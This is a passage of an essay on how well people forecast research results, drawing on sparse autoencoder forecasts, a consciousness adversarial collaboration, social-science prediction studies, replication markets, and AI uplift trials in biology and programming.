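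A claim without a deadline can never turn out false, since its supporters can always wait another year. The question must also specify what evidence counts. Mowshowitz's Manifold question excluded achievements that a laboratory kept private. It defined "roughly as good" as Claude 3 Sonnet as scoring at most 20 points lower on Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between their answers. Mowshowitz, who acted as judge, said in late May 2025 that he presumed the answer was No. He allowed a few days for counterarguments before closing the question on 2 June.

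With all of these choices made, the vague claim becomes something like this:

> Will anyone publish a paper in 2027 in which a classifier built on sparse autoencoder features catches a percentage of harmful requests at least two points higher than logistic regression on the same model's raw activations? Both classifiers must use the same training examples and be set to flag 1 per cent of harmless requests. The test must include at least 5,000 harmful requests that are absent from the training data. Only the first public version of a paper counts. If no paper reports the comparison, the answer is No. A named judge with no stake in the result will announce a provisional answer in January 2028 and allow two weeks for objections.

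The person writing such a question can test it with little effort before anyone forecasts. They give the question, without its dates, and a few existing papers to two people who have not discussed it, then check whether both give the same answer for each paper. If the answers differ, the wording needs more work.

The final question is much clearer and narrower than the original claim. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to working with known ones, and a question about harmful requests covers only a known one. Nanda's broader question on the forecasting site Metaculus was whether sparse autoencoders or a similar method would beat baselines on any practical task within a year. In October 2024 the forecast stood at 63 per cent, which Casper thought too low. A broad question stays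 closer to what people care about but gives the judge more to decide. A funder could reasonably ask one broad question and several narrow ones, and expect most of the arguments to be about the broad one.

### Why "the next paper" is a poor deadline

Casper's second set of forecasts, from 11 October 2024, fixed one weakness of the first by including a comparison with "appropriate" existing methods in each of its eight items.

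| | What the next paper would do with a sparse autoencoder | Methods it had to compete with | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find and fix a harmful behaviour that the autoencoder's training data contained | Further training and "unlearning" methods | 60% |
| 2 | Find new inputs that make the model misbehave | Standard attacks | 20% |
| 3 | Detect unusual events inside the model | Statistical anomaly detection | 20% |
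| 4 | Find and fix a harmful behaviour that the training data clearly did not contain | Further training and unlearning | 15% |
| 5 | Adapt the model by adjusting a few of its features | Other cheap ways of adapting models | 15% |
| 6 | Make changes that nobody had picked by looking at the features | Further training and model editing | 15% |
| 7 | Attack the model through its features, or train it to resist such attacks | Other attacks on internal activity | 10% |
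| 8 | Protect the model against harmful behaviours missing from the training data | Compression methods | 10% |

The forecasts were about the next sparse autoencoder paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Casper said he did not know enough about the three laboratories to give them separate probabilities. His probabilities for the eight things the paper might do add up to 165 per cent, so he expected it to do 1.65 of them on average.

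Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind thought the number was too high, and that for a Google DeepMind paper the probabilities should add up to well under 100 per cent. He wrote that if his team got good results on any one of the eight, it would probably publish a paper on that alone. Its next paper might also report negative results, test sparse autoencoders as science without applying them, or cover a use not on the list. He called "next SAE paper" a "really fragile resolution criterion", because it depended on what a team considered enough for one paper, and recommended forecasting what would happen by a given date.

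Casper replied that 1.65 items matched his expectations and did not seem crazy to him, but he accepted that Shah had a good point. If the next paper did only one thing and did it really well, he would "commit to not complaining too much". Another reader defended the total, saying Casper obviously meant the next *big* paper, but still preferred dates. Under that reading, the judge would also have to decide how big a paper has to be.

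The paper score shows how much the definition of success matters. Suppose a team succeeds at three of the eight items. A single paper reporting all three scores 3 − 1.65 = +1.35, but if the team splits the same research into three papers, the first scores 1 − 1.65 = −0.65. A careful paper of negative results would score −1.65, the lowest possible.

Giving each forecast a deadline removes this problem. It also suits evaluating an agenda, because a year without results is itself informative. But a forecaster can't add deadlines and keep the same probabilities. A 60 per cent chance that the next paper will do something implies a higher chance that some paper will do it within two years, so Casper would have had to reconsider all eight probabilities.

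### When the forecaster is also the judge

People sometimes disagree even when they accept the same facts. In the discussion under *EIS XIII*, a reader asked Casper why the steering examples did not count as a practical success. The reader wanted to know whether steering was not a practical task, or whether the paper had failed to show that features did it better than older methods. The reader thought steering was promising because features that the autoencoder finds by itself might avoid some of the failures of training a model on human ratings.

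Casper answered that the steering experiments were good but did not earn credit for items 6 or 10, because the team had chosen changes that its features already made easy and had no baseline. He thought a better test would have started from a list of edits fixed in advance. He admitted that a fair comparison with a baseline would be hard to design, since a sparse autoencoder needs a lot of computing power before anyone can make the first edit, but he thought the team should still have tried.

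These rulings are defensible, but Casper was forecaster, judge and critic at once. A critic has a reason to rule strictly, just as an Anthropic employee would have a reason to rule generously. One more item would have turned the paper's negative score positive. Casper explained his decisions openly, so readers could challenge them, but he still had the final say.

### A test whose terms both sides agreed

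Neuroscientists have gone much further in agreeing on terms beforehand. In March 2018, supporters of rival theories of consciousness met in Seattle with other researchers to plan experiments that would test the theories against each other. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who coined the term "adversarial collaboration" for such work, advised the project's leaders.

According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. The broadcast starts with a burst of activity called ignition and travels through a network in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way a network influences itself, and its supporters expect the network that matters to be mainly at the back of the brain.

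*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the first experiment, known as the Cogitate study. The researchers showed 256 people clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, with sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields, and with electrodes inside the brains of patients with epilepsy. Both sides had helped to register the predictions, the criteria for passing or failing, and the interpretation of the possible results.

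| | Integrated information theory predicted | Workspace theory predicted | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain represents what a person sees | Mainly at the back, with nothing to gain from adding prefrontal activity | In the prefrontal cortex too, whatever the person's task | Both regions distinguished faces from objects. The back also showed which way a face was turned, but the prefrontal cortex hardly did |
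| How long the activity lasts | At the back, as long as the picture is visible | In prefrontal bursts when the picture appears and when it disappears | Some sites at the back stayed active for as long as the picture lasted. The prefrontal cortex showed the first burst but not the second |
| Which regions work in step | Areas at the back, throughout the experience | The prefrontal cortex and specialised visual areas, briefly | The measure agreed in advance supported neither theory. An exploratory one found brief links, which fitted workspace theory better |

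The missing second burst was the biggest problem for workspace theory. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts, although ten electrodes in visual areas did, so the method could detect the pattern. For integrated information theory, the most serious failure was the lack of sustained synchrony at the back of the brain. This result was easier to question, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that the prediction concerned, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

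Both sides were pleased with some of the results and had explanations for the others. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) describes the team's first public presentation of the results, in New York, on a chart marked in red and green. Integrated information theory had more green, and Melanie Boly, one of its supporters, said the results corroborated its overall claim. She attributed the missing synchrony to limited sampling. Stanislas Dehaene, the chief architect of workspace theory, was happy that pictures irrelevant to the task had still produced ignition at the front of the brain. He suspected that the second burst was missing because people's minds had wandered, so they were no longer conscious of the picture when it disappeared. Kahneman had said that when adversaries meet an inconvenient result, "their IQ leaps 15 points", and had warned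 the leaders to expect explanations like these.

Critics disagreed about whether the contest was fair. Dehaene thought integrated information theory had been held to a lower standard, since nobody had tested its mathematical core. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out that evidence that consciousness depends on the back of the brain supports several theories, not this one in particular. The psychologist Olivia Carter thought the two theories were about different things. *GNW theoretical framework*, a later reply from supporters of the workspace theory, argued that the experiment had confirmed key predictions but could not test the most central ones, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, because it used only pictures that people could clearly see.

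The last complaint is correct, but workspace supporters knew about the limitation before the experiment began. The missing burst is harder to assess. Dehaene and the other leading theorists co-wrote the study's protocol, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023). It predicts in one place that activity will occur both when the picture appears and when it disappears. In another it says the second burst "possibly also" happens, and in a third that the burst depends on whether the person consciously notices the disappearance. The protocol also assumes that people will experience each picture for as long as it is on the screen. Dehaene's explanation therefore fits one sentence of the protocol and contradicts another. The experiment could not settle the matter because nobody asked participants on each trial whether they had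 noticed the picture disappear.

A follow-up study on macaques and mice has since given the second burst less weight as a test of workspace theory. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, by Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), describes the burst as "not a direct prediction" of the theory, carrying only a "weak theoretical commitment". The first protocol also predicted that prefrontal activity would fade while a picture stayed the same. In the new one, the workspace actively maintains the picture for as long as the animal is conscious of it.

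The neutral researchers did not declare a winner, and Ferrante and colleagues invited readers to weigh the evidence for themselves. The agreement was still useful, because everyone accepts that the agreed analysis did not find the second burst, and anyone can see from the earlier protocol how the prediction has changed. Without that protocol, workspace supporters could have said they never expected a second burst, and outsiders would have had trouble checking.

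### When it is reasonable to defend a theory

It is tempting to read all this as stubbornness, but a failed prediction never contradicts a theory on its own. The psychologist Paul Meehl set out the logic of a test roughly as follows:

theory + other assumptions + working instruments + correct procedure + no interference → predicted result

If the result does not appear, at least one item on the left is wrong, but we can't tell which by logic alone. Workspace supporters blamed an assumption about what participants were conscious of, supporters of integrated information theory blamed the placement of the electrodes, and either explanation could be right.

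The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists were entitled to such defences up to a point. In his account, the members of a research programme agree not to give up a hard core of claims, and when predictions fail, they adjust a protective belt of assumptions around that core. Ferrante and colleagues adopted a version of this view, noting that either side could respond to bad results by changing its claims about the brain while keeping its mathematical or computational core.

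Lakatos considered a research programme progressive if its adjustments predicted new facts and some of those predictions came true, and degenerating if they only explained away failures. When the orbit of Uranus didn't match Newton's theory, astronomers proposed that an unseen planet was affecting it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They also proposed an unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but they never found one, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the orbit. The two proposals looked equally reasonable when astronomers made them.

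By this standard, it is too early to judge the excuses in the Cogitate dispute. The electrode excuse has led to a real test, since integrated information theory can pass the connectivity part of the monkey experiment only if denser recordings find the synchrony that the human study did not find. The workspace excuse has led to a vaguer prediction, that the recordings "might" fall into two groups because animals notice the disappearance on only some trials.

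Meehl added that a theory deserves to be defended only if it has made risky predictions that came true, a record he compared to having money in the bank. In his example, an imaginary theory of the climate would impress nobody by predicting rain at some point in April, but people would take notice if it correctly named the seven days on which rain would fall.

A simple calculation shows why the record matters. Suppose that the core of a theory has probability c of being true, that everything else in the test is sound with probability a, and that the two are independent. Suppose also that the predicted result appears only if both hold. After a miss, the probability that the core is true is

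c(1 − a) / (1 − ca)

If a is 0.7, a missed prediction lowers the probability of a theory with a strong record from 0.9 to 0.73, and its supporters can fairly suspect the rest of the test. The same miss lowers the probability of an unproven theory from 0.5 to 0.23. If the two sides check their methods beforehand and raise a to 0.95, there is less room for excuses in both cases, and a miss lowers the first theory's probability to 0.31 and the second's to 0.05.

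Sparse autoencoders have some credibility because they found readable features in a commercial model when there was real doubt that they would. That success supports the claim that the method scales, but it gives much less support to the claim that the method is useful for safety. To support the safety claim, sparse autoencoders would have to beat baselines that critics expected them to lose to.

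Bayne (2025) argues in *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* that a field that does not yet know which approach is right can benefit when some researchers defend their theories longer than the evidence warrants, provided the field has other ways to correct itself. A funder need not be as patient as a theorist, though, because money spent on one agenda is not available for another.

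### Judges, signed interpretations and stopping rules

An independent judge is the simplest remedy, and using one would have taken little work for Casper's forecasts. Two people who know the field could each mark the paper without seeing the other's answers, and a third could settle any differences. Complete independence is rare in a small field. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the ARC-COGITATE project's own account of its study, lists Boly both as a proponent of integrated information theory and as a leader of a site that recorded from implanted electrodes, although other people collected the data. In AI safety, most people who can judge an interpretability paper have worked with, or hope to work for, one of the laboratories involved. Asking judges to declare such ties and publish their reasons is probably more realistic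 than finding judges who have no ties.

Judges can settle whether something happened, but they have much less authority over what it means, so both sides need to sign an interpretation in advance. The animal protocol is stricter about this than the human one. It gives each possible outcome a letter and lists the letters each theory needs to pass. Strong evidence means a Bayes factor above 10, so the data must be more than ten times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. Forecasters could also copy the human protocol's chart of outcomes, which marks clear failures in red and negative results that might come from limits of the method in yellow. A team that has to mark these before the experiment can't reclassify a clear failure as a limit of the method afterwards.

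Before an interpretability paper's results are known, critics and supporters might sign a statement that if sparse autoencoders do worse than logistic regression at detecting harmful requests, this counts against using them as monitors but not against using them to discover new concepts. People could still change their minds later, but the statement would show that they had.

Neither consciousness protocol commits anyone to abandon a theory, and Gibbons and colleagues say they will not treat their results as definitive proof for or against one. A research team can promise more, because it can stop working on a method without deciding that the theory behind it is false. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did something like this in 2025. According to *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, the team gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority after they failed to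 beat simple baselines in large evaluations.

A stopping rule written in advance should not depend on a single result. Suppose that a good agenda has a 40 per cent chance of passing each independent test and a bad one has a 5 per cent chance. A team that gives up after one failure will drop a good agenda 60 per cent of the time. If it gives up only after failing all five of five tests, it will drop a good agenda about 8 per cent of the time and a bad one about 77 per cent of the time. But a bad agenda then gets five tests' worth of money and time.

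Teams can also make a stopping rule ineffective by choosing tests they are almost certain to pass. A funder can check for this before accepting the rule by asking several outsiders how likely the team is to trigger it. If they say 2 per cent, the rule commits the team to very little. Such forecasts are useful even if nobody trusts them to judge the agenda itself.

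## How accurately people predict results in social science

Most of the evidence on how accurately outsiders forecast research results comes from social science, and much of it from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website led by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Eva Vivalt. A research team posts a description of its study with a short survey, and visitors predict the results before the team publishes them. In one survey, visitors predicted how the price of a laptop repair would depend on the script the customer used.

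In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed all 100 projects that teams posted from 2020 to 2024, 66 of which had results. The projects had attracted 53,298 forecasts from more than 4,700 people. Vivalt (2025) reports 1,482 key questions, or about 36 forecasts per question.

On average, forecasters overestimated treatment effects, but the average forecast was "quite predictive" of the real effect. For example, suppose five programmes raise test scores by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and a crowd predicts 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The forecasts correlate perfectly with the results, but each is 5 points too high. Predicting no effect for every programme would be off by only 2 points on average.

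Forecasters have done worse than a rule that always predicts no effect. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, examined five studies in which 640 professional behavioural scientists predicted the results of experiments. The scientists did no better than simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect", and often did worse. Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025), in *Predicting Social Science Results*, collected 104 papers with forecasts of more than 3,000 outcomes and found that results differed significantly from the average forecast more often than from zero.

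However, Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, found that the best language model's average squared error was about half that of always predicting zero. Claims about forecasters' accuracy also need a baseline for comparison.

### Why a crowd beats most of its members

*Predicting Experimental Results*, by DellaVigna and Pope, is the best-known demonstration of how well a crowd can forecast. They asked 208 academic experts to predict how much effort online workers would put into a dull typing task under 15 treatments, such as various kinds of payment and encouragement. The correlation between the experts' average forecast and the workers' actual effort was 0.77. Individual experts did much worse, and 96 per cent of them were less accurate than the average forecast.

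Part of each person's error is their own, and part of it is common to everyone. If the common part is b, and individual forecasts scatter independently around the crowd's average with standard deviation s, the average of n forecasts has

expected squared error = b² + s²/n

Averaging forecasts shrinks the second term, because some people guess too high and others too low, but doesn't change the first. Suppose a tutoring programme will raise scores by 2 points, and the forecasts have a mean of 5 points and a standard deviation of 6. Then b is 3 and s is 6.

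| Forecasters averaged | Typical error, in points (square root of the expected squared error) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 3.1 |
| No limit | 3.0 |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the first few forecasters. This is encouraging for AI safety, where it might be easy to find five people who understand a question about sparse autoencoders but very hard to find a hundred. The platform's researchers report that even a small crowd can improve the forecasts teams use to plan their studies.

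The calculation assumes that people's errors are independent. If they have all read the same blog post, much of their error is shared. With a correlation of 0.3 between any two people's errors, the average of 100 forecasts in the example would typically be off by 4.5 points, more than the average of five independent forecasts. Deference to prominent colleagues would also correlate errors, so anyone who collects forecasts from alignment researchers should do so privately, before they discuss the question.

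### Where the optimism comes from

When averaged forecasts are wrong, they are usually too optimistic. In *How can you use the Social Science Prediction Platform for development papers?*, David McKenzie and Edward Miguel give several examples from their own work. In one, Miguel and co-authors found that housing subsidies for refugees in Jordan had no effect, or a negative one, on some of the main outcomes. The effects were typically smaller than researchers and policy experts had predicted.

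In McKenzie's example, three programmes to reduce irregular migration from The Gambia also had smaller effects than experts predicted. When the team designed the trial, the country had the highest rate of irregular migration in Africa. Then the government changed, European asylum laws changed and the pandemic began, and migration fell even without the programmes. Local experts still believed that far more people were leaving than actually were. A programme can't prevent journeys that people have already decided not to make, so anyone who overestimated how many people were leaving would probably expect too large an effect.

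Published research may also mislead forecasters in the same direction. A study's estimate is the true effect plus some chance error, and a small study is more likely to find a statistically significant effect when that error exaggerates it. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) consider results that only just reach the usual threshold for significance, a p-value of 0.05. They estimate that if researchers repeated such a study with the same number of participants, the chance of another significant result in the same direction would be about 25 per cent in experimental economics and 10 per cent in experiments from *Science* and *Nature*. Forecasters who take the published effects at face value will therefore overestimate the effect in the next study, and even a large group will share this error if they have read the same papers.

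Better information does not always improve forecasts. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, Ahrenshop and colleagues asked PhD students, faculty and policy practitioners to predict the effects of a field trial, and told a random subset that a pilot had found no effect. The forecasts were far too optimistic, and the news about the pilot made little difference. People who described themselves as experts in the area were especially resistant to it. Followers of a research agenda will often have seen early disappointing results and may make the same mistake, which is a worry for anyone who hopes to use forecasts to hold the agenda to account.

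Forecasters are often too optimistic, but not always. Nicholas Otis describes how academics' forecasts underestimated the long-term effects of a community development programme in Sierra Leone. A funder who automatically marked down every forecast would have made that error worse.

Consistent optimism, however, is fairly easy to reduce. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts and giving more weight to accurate forecasters. If earlier tutoring programmes had typically achieved 40 per cent of the average forecast, the crowd's forecast of 5 points would become 2. Like the correction to the paper score, this adjustment requires a record of comparable cases.

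### Why ranking is easier than predicting sizes, and when it isn't

A funder often needs to know only which of two projects will do better. Shared optimism matters less for this comparison, because an error that raises both forecasts equally doesn't change which is higher. Suppose one tutoring programme will raise scores by 2 points and another by 4, and people overestimate both by about 3. Their average forecasts will be close to 5 and 7, which are far too high but still rank the programmes correctly.

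Individual errors could still reverse the order. If these errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6, and independent between the two programmes, a single forecaster will pick the better programme about 59 per cent of the time, and the average of 16 forecasters will pick it about 83 per cent of the time. Funders are more likely to need help when programmes are close, but if the two differ by only half a point, even the average of 16 forecasters will be right only 59 per cent of the time.

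DellaVigna and Pope's results fit this account. Besides the 208 experts, they collected forecasts from 160 MBA students and 762 online workers. As a group, the experts predicted effect sizes better than the others but ranked the treatments no better. Much of what experts contribute is probably knowledge of the general scale of such effects, which forecasters don't need in order to rank treatments.

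A shared error cancels only if it affects both options in the same way. Evans and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers handed in "lost" wallets containing different amounts of money and counted how many came back.

| | No money | $13 | $94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return rate that economists predicted | 69% | 69% | 66% |
| Actual return rate | 39% | 57% | 66% |

The economists predicted exactly how often people would return the wallet with the most money, but they got the direction of the main effect wrong. They expected money to make people slightly less honest, and it made them much more honest. Asking more economists with the same view of human nature would not have corrected this error.

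There are other examples of this failure. McKenzie and Miguel mention a trial in Sierra Leone that compared three ways of paying incentives to community health workers and their supervisors, in which the most successful arrangement was not the one most forecasters had favoured. Evans and colleagues also tested rankings more broadly, checking whether forecasters could pick the better of two policies that researchers had tried on the same outcome. They combined the forecasts in six ways, including the mean, the median and the share of people who preferred each policy, and only some of the six beat random guessing. This is a weak result for what should be the easier task, and it gives funders reason to be wary of ranking agendas by forecasts alone.

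### Who forecasts well

Academics on the platform were "slightly" more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's field made no difference. DellaVigna and Pope had already found that accuracy did not rise with forecasters' citations, academic rank, field or experience with the type of experiment. Results like these surprised the forecasters.

Forecasters still need enough knowledge to understand the study. Every forecaster reads a description of it, which supplies many of the relevant facts, and the 208 experts all knew enough to make sense of that description. Beyond that point, more seniority or specialisation added little. In interpretability, someone who has never heard of a sparse autoencoder could hardly start on Casper's list, but there is no reason to assume that the most famous researcher in the field would predict better than a competent graduate student.

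Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that more confident forecasters were less accurate. Vivalt notes that this contradicts most of the literature, and DellaVigna and Pope had found that confidence predicted accuracy to some extent, especially among non-experts. Because the platform can track the same people across studies, Vivalt could trace the new result to overconfident forecasters. A funder who gives extra weight to the most confident forecasters may therefore be favouring less accurate ones.

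A person's record is more useful, because people who were accurate on one study tended to be accurate on others. DellaVigna and Vivalt identified a group of "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records. DellaVigna and Pope also used measures of effort, confidence and demonstrated ability to identify superforecasters among non-experts, and this group outperformed the experts on forecasts that were not used to select them.

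Practice alone doesn't seem to make people accurate forecasters. The platform pays a panel to answer most of its surveys. Panel members were more accurate than other users, but people who returned repeatedly without joining the panel were not. The panel may be better because its members are paid, because they take the work seriously, or because better forecasters apply. Identifying accurate forecasters for AI safety is difficult in practice because a useful track record requires many resolved questions, and so far few people have answered more than a handful about safety papers.

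### Predicting which findings will replicate

Forecasts of replications resemble Casper's forecasts more than forecasts of effect sizes do, because the answer is usually yes or no. A team repeats a published experiment, and the replication succeeds if it finds a significant effect in the same direction as the original. Some organisers ask researchers for probabilities. Others set up a prediction market, where people trade a contract that pays, for example, $1 if the study replicates and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 70 cents then implies roughly a 70 per cent chance that the study will replicate.

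Evans and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between market prices and replication outcomes, and of 0.47 for surveys. To see what 0.54 means, suppose that half of all replications succeed and that the market is well calibrated. The difference between its average price for studies that replicate and its average price for those that don't is then the square of the correlation:

0.54² ≈ 0.29

The average forecast probability would be about 65 per cent for the successes and about 35 per cent for the failures. Such forecasts would help someone decide which findings to check first, but they would be a poor reason to dismiss any particular one.

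Much of this skill may come from information already in the original paper. Vu and Faridani used all the test results in a field to estimate how large its true effects tend to be, then used that estimate to calculate how likely a finding with a given p-value was to replicate. They compared their formula with prediction markets on 70 replications.

| | Formula's Brier score | Markets' Brier score |
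|---|---|---|
| Experimental economics | 0.188 | 0.226 |
| Psychology | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| Social science in *Science* and *Nature* | 0.217 | 0.190 |
| All three, equally weighted | 0.216 | 0.220 |

The overall difference is too small to show that the formula is better, and the markets did better in one of the three fields. But traders who could read the papers, and perhaps knew the authors' reputations, did no better overall than a formula that used only the strength of the statistical evidence. Neither score was much better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50 per cent. The markets also tended to be too optimistic, although the evidence for this was marginal.

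Cancer researchers were much too optimistic about whether preclinical studies would replicate. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* describes their forecasts for the first six replications in a large project. On average, they gave a 75 per cent chance that a replication would find a significant effect and a 50 per cent chance that it would match the original effect's size. None of the five replications with results by then found a significant effect or matched the original size. Six studies are too few to measure calibration, but the errors were all optimistic, as they often are in social science.

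People who forecast a new interpretability paper have less to go on than these traders, who had the original study's estimate and p-value. When a paper tries something for the first time, the nearest substitute is the record of similar attempts, such as how often new interpretability tools have beaten simple baselines.

### From a fixed experiment to a team's next paper

In nearly all of this research, the team had fixed the experiment before anyone made a forecast. Forecasters knew the treatments and the outcome, and had only to predict a number or a yes or no. An AI safety team chooses what to try next, and chooses again when it decides what to publish. The probability that its next paper will show a new tool beating a baseline is therefore a product:

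P(paper shows a win) = P(paper reports the comparison) × P(win, if reported)

If the two probabilities are 30 and 50 per cent, multiplying them gives 15 per cent. The social science research is about predicting something like the second, and provides almost no evidence of how well outsiders can guess the first. Expertise might matter much more for the first, because someone who talks to the team, or has worked in a similar one, may know what it is working on, as Casper thought he did for one of his ten items.

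It is better to ask about the two factors separately. Forecasters can estimate how likely the paper is to report the comparison and, if it does, how likely the tool is to win. A funder could then see whether wrong guesses about the team's plans are hurting the forecasts of a group that predicts experiments well.

Even the second question differs from those on the platform, because a team may be more willing to publish a win than a loss. Suppose a laboratory compares its tool with baselines on ten tasks, and the tool wins on four. If the laboratory publishes all four wins but only one of the six losses, the tool will have won 80 per cent of the published comparisons. A forecaster who correctly judged that it wins 40 per cent of the time would look far too pessimistic.

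The platform has some protection against selective publication because a project stays on its list even if no results appear. Readers can see that 34 of the first 100 projects in DellaVigna and Vivalt's data had no results, but nobody outside a laboratory can count the comparisons it ran and left out. Selective publication could also mean that the usual correction for optimism makes a forecast worse. If a funder lowered the forecaster's 40 per cent because social scientists tend to expect too much, the forecast would move further from both the true 40 per cent and the 80 per cent that readers will see.

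## How accurately people and language models predict results about AI

People who forecast the effects of social programmes usually overestimate them. Forecasters also overestimated how much AI would help people in two randomised trials, one with beginners doing laboratory biology and the other with experienced programmers. Both groups of forecasters had a clear question and a description of the experiment, so vague wording does not explain their errors.

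### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology, studied whether language models help novices with the kind of laboratory work involved in reconstructing a virus. It gave 153 novices the materials, minimal instructions and eight weeks. The core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus by putting DNA into human cells. Active Site randomly assigned the novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

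In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare forecasts of a study's results with the actual results. Before the results were in, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted what share of each study group would complete all three tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
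| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Actual success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median biosecurity expert's forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The difference between the actual rates was not statistically significant.

The actual rates correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other, so luck could have affected them a lot. If the true success rate with AI had been 10 per cent, the chance that four or fewer of some 77 people succeeded would still have been about 11 per cent. Luck doesn't explain the whole forecasting error, though, because at a true rate of 16 per cent, the superforecasters' median forecast, the chance of so few successes would have been about 0.4 per cent.

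The superforecasters were closest, apparently because they judged much better how rarely beginners succeed at this work at all, not because they understood AI better. They and the virologists expected AI to help by a similar amount, since the superforecasters' medians for the AI and internet groups were 8 points apart and the virologists' were 10 points apart. Virologists may find it hard to imagine how difficult their routine tasks are for a novice. As with the behavioural scientists in Bowen's study, a prediction of no effect was hard to beat. Someone who took the superforecasters' 8 per cent for the internet group and assumed that AI would make no difference would have missed the AI group's result by about 3 points, while the median superforecaster missed by about 11.

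The ranking of the three groups is also less certain than it looks. Parry and colleagues compared virologists with everyone else, and superforecasters with the experts, and neither difference reached the usual threshold for significance. When they resampled the data, the groups kept the same order more than 75 per cent of the time. They call the order robust, which seems too strong, but they acknowledge that a single noisy result can't show that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the field. The result does fit the social science evidence. The 15 people with the best scores across 12 questions about the trial were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists.

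### What the forecasters thought the result would mean

Beginners' success in a laboratory matters mainly because of the harm it might lead to. Survey respondents therefore also estimated how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold difference.

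The forecasters also estimated the chance of an outbreak if the trial were repeated in 2026 with newer models. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent if only 5 per cent of the beginners with AI succeeded, 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent succeeded (compared with 5 per cent of those without AI), and 1.3 per cent if 50 per cent succeeded. A tenfold rise in beginners' success therefore raised the estimate about fourfold.

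These conditional forecasts estimate how much a result would matter, which a forecast of the result alone can't do. But nobody can check them, because 2028 provides only one observation, and a year without such an outbreak is almost as likely at a risk of 1.3 per cent as at 0.3 per cent.

Checking whether people changed their minds is easier. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, it fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent. The forecasters made much larger cuts to their estimates of beginners' ability to make a virus from start to finish. They seem to have treated the trial as strong evidence about beginners but weak evidence about outbreaks, which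 is reasonable if skilled people account for most of the risk.

The forecasts of outbreak risk also became much more alike. But the respondents had seen both the results and one another's forecasts, so it is unclear how much of the agreement came from the results.

After learning how badly beginners had done, the forecasters predicted that 7 per cent of participants using AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11 per cent in 2030. They may have overcorrected, since the trial tested models from mid-2025 and Parry and colleagues note that AI's benchmark scores have tended to exceed forecasters' near-term expectations. People can underestimate how fast those scores will rise and still overestimate how much AI will help beginners with laboratory work. Correcting for optimism found in one kind of forecast could therefore make the other kind less accurate.

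### Programmers who thought AI had saved them time

In the programming trial, forecasters got even the direction of the effect wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which was run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI tools.

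Economists predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39 per cent, machine learning experts predicted 38 per cent, and the developers doing the tasks predicted 24 per cent. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

The experts had money at stake, though not much. They predicted the ratio of the time without AI to the time with it, and METR offered to pay

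$50 × (1 − squared error), or nothing if this was negative

A predicted saving of 39 per cent corresponds to a ratio of 1.64. The true ratio was 0.84, so that prediction would have earned about $18. A prediction of no effect would have earned nearly $49.

Earlier studies may have misled everyone in the same way. Two experiments with set programming exercises had found that AI cut completion times by 21 and 56 per cent, and studies in real workplaces had found 14 to 51 per cent more output. Becker and colleagues doubted that these results would apply to developers maintaining a million lines of mature code. One of the exercises was to write a very basic web server, and developers can write more lines of code without getting more done. But an expert who knew this literature and took it at face value would have predicted a large time saving.

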